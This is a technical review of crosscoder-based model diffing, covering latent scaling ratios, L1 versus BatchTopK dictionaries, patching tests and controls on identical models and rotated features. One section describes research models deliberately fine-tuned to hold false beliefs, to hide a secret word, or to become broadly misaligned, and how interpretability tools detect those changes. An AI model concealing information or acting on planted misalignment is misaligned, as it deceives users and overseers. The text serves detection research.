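$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\langle d_j^{\text{chat}},h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rangle}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

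Fitting the chat model's activations in the same way gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the result is the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. The base coefficient alone would be hard to interpret because models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so a direction that is new in the chat model can still overlap with other concepts in the base model.

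In the apology example, the ratio is 0.8/2, or 0.4. For the decoupled latent, it is 80/90, or 0.89, because the concept is missing from the base model on 10 of the latent's 90 inputs and equally strong in both models on the other 80.

Two further ratios distinguish between the errors. The error ratio replaces each model's activations with the remainder that the other latents fail to reconstruct. If shrinkage has removed the base direction, the concept is still in that remainder. The reconstruction ratio instead uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activations, which contains the concept if other latents represent it.

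| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage (strengths 2 and 0.8) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling (80 of 90 inputs shared) | 0 | 0.89 |
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Properly shared latent | about 1 | about 1 |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. As a positive control for shared concepts, they computed both ratios for a sample of latents with similar lengths in the two models, which should give high values. They had no matching set of latents known to be absent from the base model, so nobody knows how often the cutoffs reject a real difference.

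### Gemma and four other pairs

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and 2,132 of them had a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134 chat-only latents, and one of them had a ratio above 0.6.

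The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of one chat-only latent and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. Some of these pairs were active on many of the same inputs, as decoupling predicts. But about 60 percent were active mainly on different inputs, which suggests that the models encode some concepts the same way but use them in different contexts. Calling those latents exclusive may or may not be wrong, depending again on what "shared" means.

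The pattern held for other models, including one fine-tuned on medical text and one trained further on reasoning problems.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: share above 0.6 | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
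| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

For the last two models, Minder and colleagues give the BatchTopK crosscoder an error rate of 0 percent. That is generous, because the crosscoder reported no differences for these models and so could not have reported false ones. The medical model probably had some new features. Thirteen BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, but none passed the usual cutoff for the lengths of the two directions.

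BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents, so Minder and colleagues also tried a version that selects the most active latents separately for each model. This version produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed both tests did not increase. So the bias seems to prevent some false findings of difference. The planted toy model showed a similar trade-off between recall and false positives.

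### Patching latents into the base model

Latent scaling is only an indirect measure, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour.

1. Choose a set $S$ of latents and add their chat contributions to the base model's activation:

$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

2. Run the result through the remaining layers of the chat model.
3. Compare the predictions with the chat model's normal ones, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

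If the latents contain what chat-tuning changed, adding them should reduce the divergence. The researchers tested this on 512 conversations. From each crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to the chat model, judging by the lengths of their directions, and compared the top half with the bottom half.

For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half cut the divergence over the first few tokens of a response by 50 percent, and the bottom half cut it by 6 percent. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half, or worse. But when the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the best half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. Using all the latents cut the early divergence by 78 percent with both crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured as much of the difference between the models as the BatchTopK crosscoder, and the error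 was in how its latents were labeled.

The test supports the BatchTopK ranking more than it supports the "chat-only" category. Of the 1,588 latents in the top half, at most 134 met the cutoff for that category. A latent can also reduce the divergence because the chat model uses a concept the base model already had more strongly, so reducing the divergence does not show that the concept was missing from the base model.

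Both dictionaries missed much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over full responses, all the latents together cut the divergence by 59 percent. Replacing the base model's reconstruction error with the chat model's cut it slightly more, although that error is the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to capture. About 40 percent of the BatchTopK chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's full activations at those markers alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

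### Ten deliberately altered models

Chat-tuning changes many things at once, and nobody has a list of them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, instead used ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to produce a known behaviour:

- two trained on synthetic documents to hold a false belief, one about a Kansas abortion vote and one about baking cakes
- one that hints at the word "gold" but refuses to reveal it
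- one that acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers
- six that became broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

Such narrow changes have little effect on the total reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder can ignore them at almost no cost. Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

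$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\lVert\big(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}\big)-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, and $N$ is the set of latents not reserved for shared features, which make up 80 percent of the dictionary. The subtraction cancels whatever the models have in common, so a small change is no longer a small part of the total. The training data also include answers to 200,000 general prompts, and each model wrote half of the answers. Both models process every answer, which gives the crosscoder more text where their activations are likely to differ.

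For each altered model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three latents in $N$ whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the base model. They steered the model by adding or subtracting a latent's direction while it generated text. They also read the texts on which each latent was most active. They counted the method as successful if at least one of the three latents clearly matched the known change.

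| Method | Altered models identified |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

For the third row, the paper names five models that this crosscoder identified but gives the count as four. The methods would rank in the same order with either number.

Kassem and colleagues call each failure a "method-level" false positive, which gives the four methods rates of 0, 40, 60 and 60 percent. Most researchers would call these failures misses, or false negatives. Delta-Crosscoder's rate of 0 percent means that it missed none of the ten changes, so it is not comparable with the false-positive rates of Minder and colleagues or of Jiralerspong and Bricken. In most of the altered models, only the highest-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect. Counting the other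 two as false positives would give a rate of two thirds for those models, but that might be too harsh, since a latent can reflect a real change without visibly affecting behaviour.

The criterion for success was fairly lenient. For the model that prefers cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it mostly produced more talk about animals in general. Kassem and colleagues also tested whether a language model that wasn't told what the fine-tuning was about could infer it from each latent's most activating texts and a pair of steered responses. Its answers got perfect grades for the hidden word. Compared with the Activation Difference Lens, a method in which an AI agent questions the model interactively, its grades were similar for the false beliefs and the misaligned models but lower for the preference for cats.

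Steering also worked on the base models. The base model's normal answer is that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but adding the cake latent's direction reversed that answer. Its later layers could therefore already use that direction, as expected when narrow fine-tuning leaves most of a network almost unchanged. An "exclusive" latent is thus one that normally activates only in the fine-tuned model, even if the base model can also use its direction.

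### Identical copies and pairs of seeds

If a crosscoder compares a model with an identical copy, every exclusive latent is an error. Kassem and colleagues ran this negative control on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each latent in $N$, they added the lengths of its two directions and computed one copy's share of the total, which would be 0.5 for a perfectly shared latent. All values were between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent had a meaningful effect when used for steering.

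Delta-Crosscoder was almost certain to pass this test. Identical copies have identical activations on the same text, so the difference is always zero, and the extra loss pushes the two directions of every latent in $N$ to be equal. The same control would be more informative for an L1 crosscoder, because splitting a shared latent into two exclusive ones does not increase the L1 penalty, even when the models are the same.

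This appears to be the only published crosscoder run on identical models, and there seem to be none on models trained from different seeds. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) averages its results over three crosscoder seeds, but the models it compares are pretraining checkpoints.

The closest evidence on pairs of seeds comes from sparse autoencoders. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied a dictionary trained on one network to another trained from a different seed, and the dictionary reconstructed the second network's activations badly. Rotating the activations first largely solved the problem. In small two-layer transformers, the share of variance explained came within 0.025 of the dictionary's result on the network it was trained on, and in the language model Pythia-70m it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. A crosscoder could presumably account for such a rotation, since each latent has a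 separate direction for each model. Reconstruction alone is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the features are universal up to a rotation, as the tests with planted concepts showed.

Two models trained from different seeds would be a less certain control than identical copies, since they may learn some different features. A compromise would be to train two copies of a model a little further on the same general text, in a different order for each copy. Their activations would then differ, but there would be no intended difference for the crosscoder to find.

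### Llama against Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared two models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Their dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5 percent reserved for each model. Since nobody knows which features are exclusive in such a pair, they devised an exclusivity score.

1. Train an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
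2. Use it to translate a latent's direction into the other model.
3. Steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, at strengths from 0 to 10, while they answer three open questions such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Ask another language model, Claude Opus 4.1, to rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect did not carry over at all. Before comparing designs, the researchers dropped latents that were inactive, were hard to interpret or had no clear effect on their own model.

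Most of the reserved latents that remained scored 5. For the standard crosscoder, the researchers took the 500 most one-sided latents for each model. These latents' scores fell into two groups, with many at 1. Even these latents had a direction in the other model, on average about an eighth as long as the one in their own model for Llama's latents and a fifth as long for Qwen's. Scores for shared latents were nearly the same in both designs. The reserved latents therefore seem harder to transfer, as expected for latents that were never used to reconstruct the other model's activations.

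Transfer can also fail because the map is poor. One of the paper's examples of a highly exclusive latent is a Llama latent for floating islands. Adding this latent's direction to Llama made it write about floating islands, but adding the translated direction to Qwen made it repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen can almost certainly represent islands. This is compatible with Jiralerspong and Bricken's use of "exclusive", which means that a specific representation has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, not that the other model lacks the concept. But a bad translation of that one direction would produce the same score even if Qwen had such a counterpart.

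The paper's formula may make bad translations more likely, because it adds the map's constant to every translated direction. The constant is needed to translate a whole activation but not a direction, which is a difference between activations. A large constant would push Qwen the same way for every latent. Qwen drifts into repetitive remarks about "the user" in three of the paper's five examples, which fits this explanation, although steering too hard in any direction might have the same effect. Scores for random directions, and for concepts both models are known to have, would show how much the map contributes.

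The evidence is better for a few individual latents. One of Qwen's reserved latents affects how much the model supports the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one of Llama's affects how strongly it asserts American superiority. On 30 prompts for each latent, steering changed the answers of the model it was reserved for and had almost no effect on the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five crosscoders with different seeds or numbers of reserved latents. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five and the American superiority latent in four, while latents for narrower Chinese political positions appeared in two or three. Most of the other exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend using the method to find candidates that need further checks.

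### Features that rotate during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may also keep a concept but change its direction. A crosscoder can represent this correctly with one latent whose two directions are at an angle to each other. The usual labels depend only on length, so they ignore the angle. In the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma, 61 percent of shared latents had directions with a cosine above 0.9. The other 39 percent were still labeled shared, though their directions were at least 26 degrees apart. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore sorts latents by angle as well as length and puts rotated features in a separate class. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoder directions to follow features as a model learns a series of tasks.

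A rotated feature that looks new is a harder problem. The L1 penalty is the same for two exclusive latents as for one shared latent with two directions, whatever the angle between them. Latent scaling may not catch the error, because it looks for the chat direction in the base model. If a concept has the same strength in both models but its directions are 80 degrees apart, the ratio is the cosine of 80 degrees, or 0.17, and the latent looks chat-specific. By Lindsey and colleagues' definition the feature is still shared, since it is active on the same inputs. BatchTopK at least encourages a single shared latent, because two latents would count twice towards the limit.

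Dictionaries trained on the difference between two models have a similar weakness. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the changes caused by LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small matrices to a model, and matched each of the 16,384 latents to the most similar direction in the base model's dictionary. The average cosine was about 0.071, which is close to chance, because the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.067. The paper describes the result as slightly above the value of 0 expected for random directions, but that value applies to a single random pair, not to the best of many matches.

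The low cosines still don't show that the features are new. If a direction of length 1 rotates by an angle $\theta$, the difference between the new and old directions has a cosine of $-\sin(\theta/2)$ with the old one, which is −0.09 for a rotation of 10 degrees. So when a feature rotates slightly, the difference is almost perpendicular to the old direction, and a search for matching directions would classify it as new.

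Keeping the old dictionary can also exaggerate a change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), activations before and after fine-tuning had cosines above 0.96, but the cosine between their latent activations in a fixed sparse autoencoder fell as low as 0.557. The paper calls this hidden divergence. However, two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by about 28 percent of that length, which may be enough to switch many latents on or off. Testing random changes of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning.

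*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, proposed following each feature directly by training a dictionary on the model before fine-tuning, then continuing to train it on the fine-tuned model. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so its change in direction can be measured. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) prefers this method to crosscoders because a single shared decoder would average rotations away. That objection applies to designs that force a latent to have the same direction in both models, but not to the standard crosscoder. Following a dictionary through further training also needs its own control, because the dictionary's directions may keep moving even if the model stays the same.

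To test rotation directly, an experimenter could copy one model's activations and rotate one feature's direction in the copy by a known angle, leaving everything else unchanged. The correct result would be one rotated feature and no new ones. Repeating the test at larger angles would show the angle at which a crosscoder starts to produce two exclusive latents instead.
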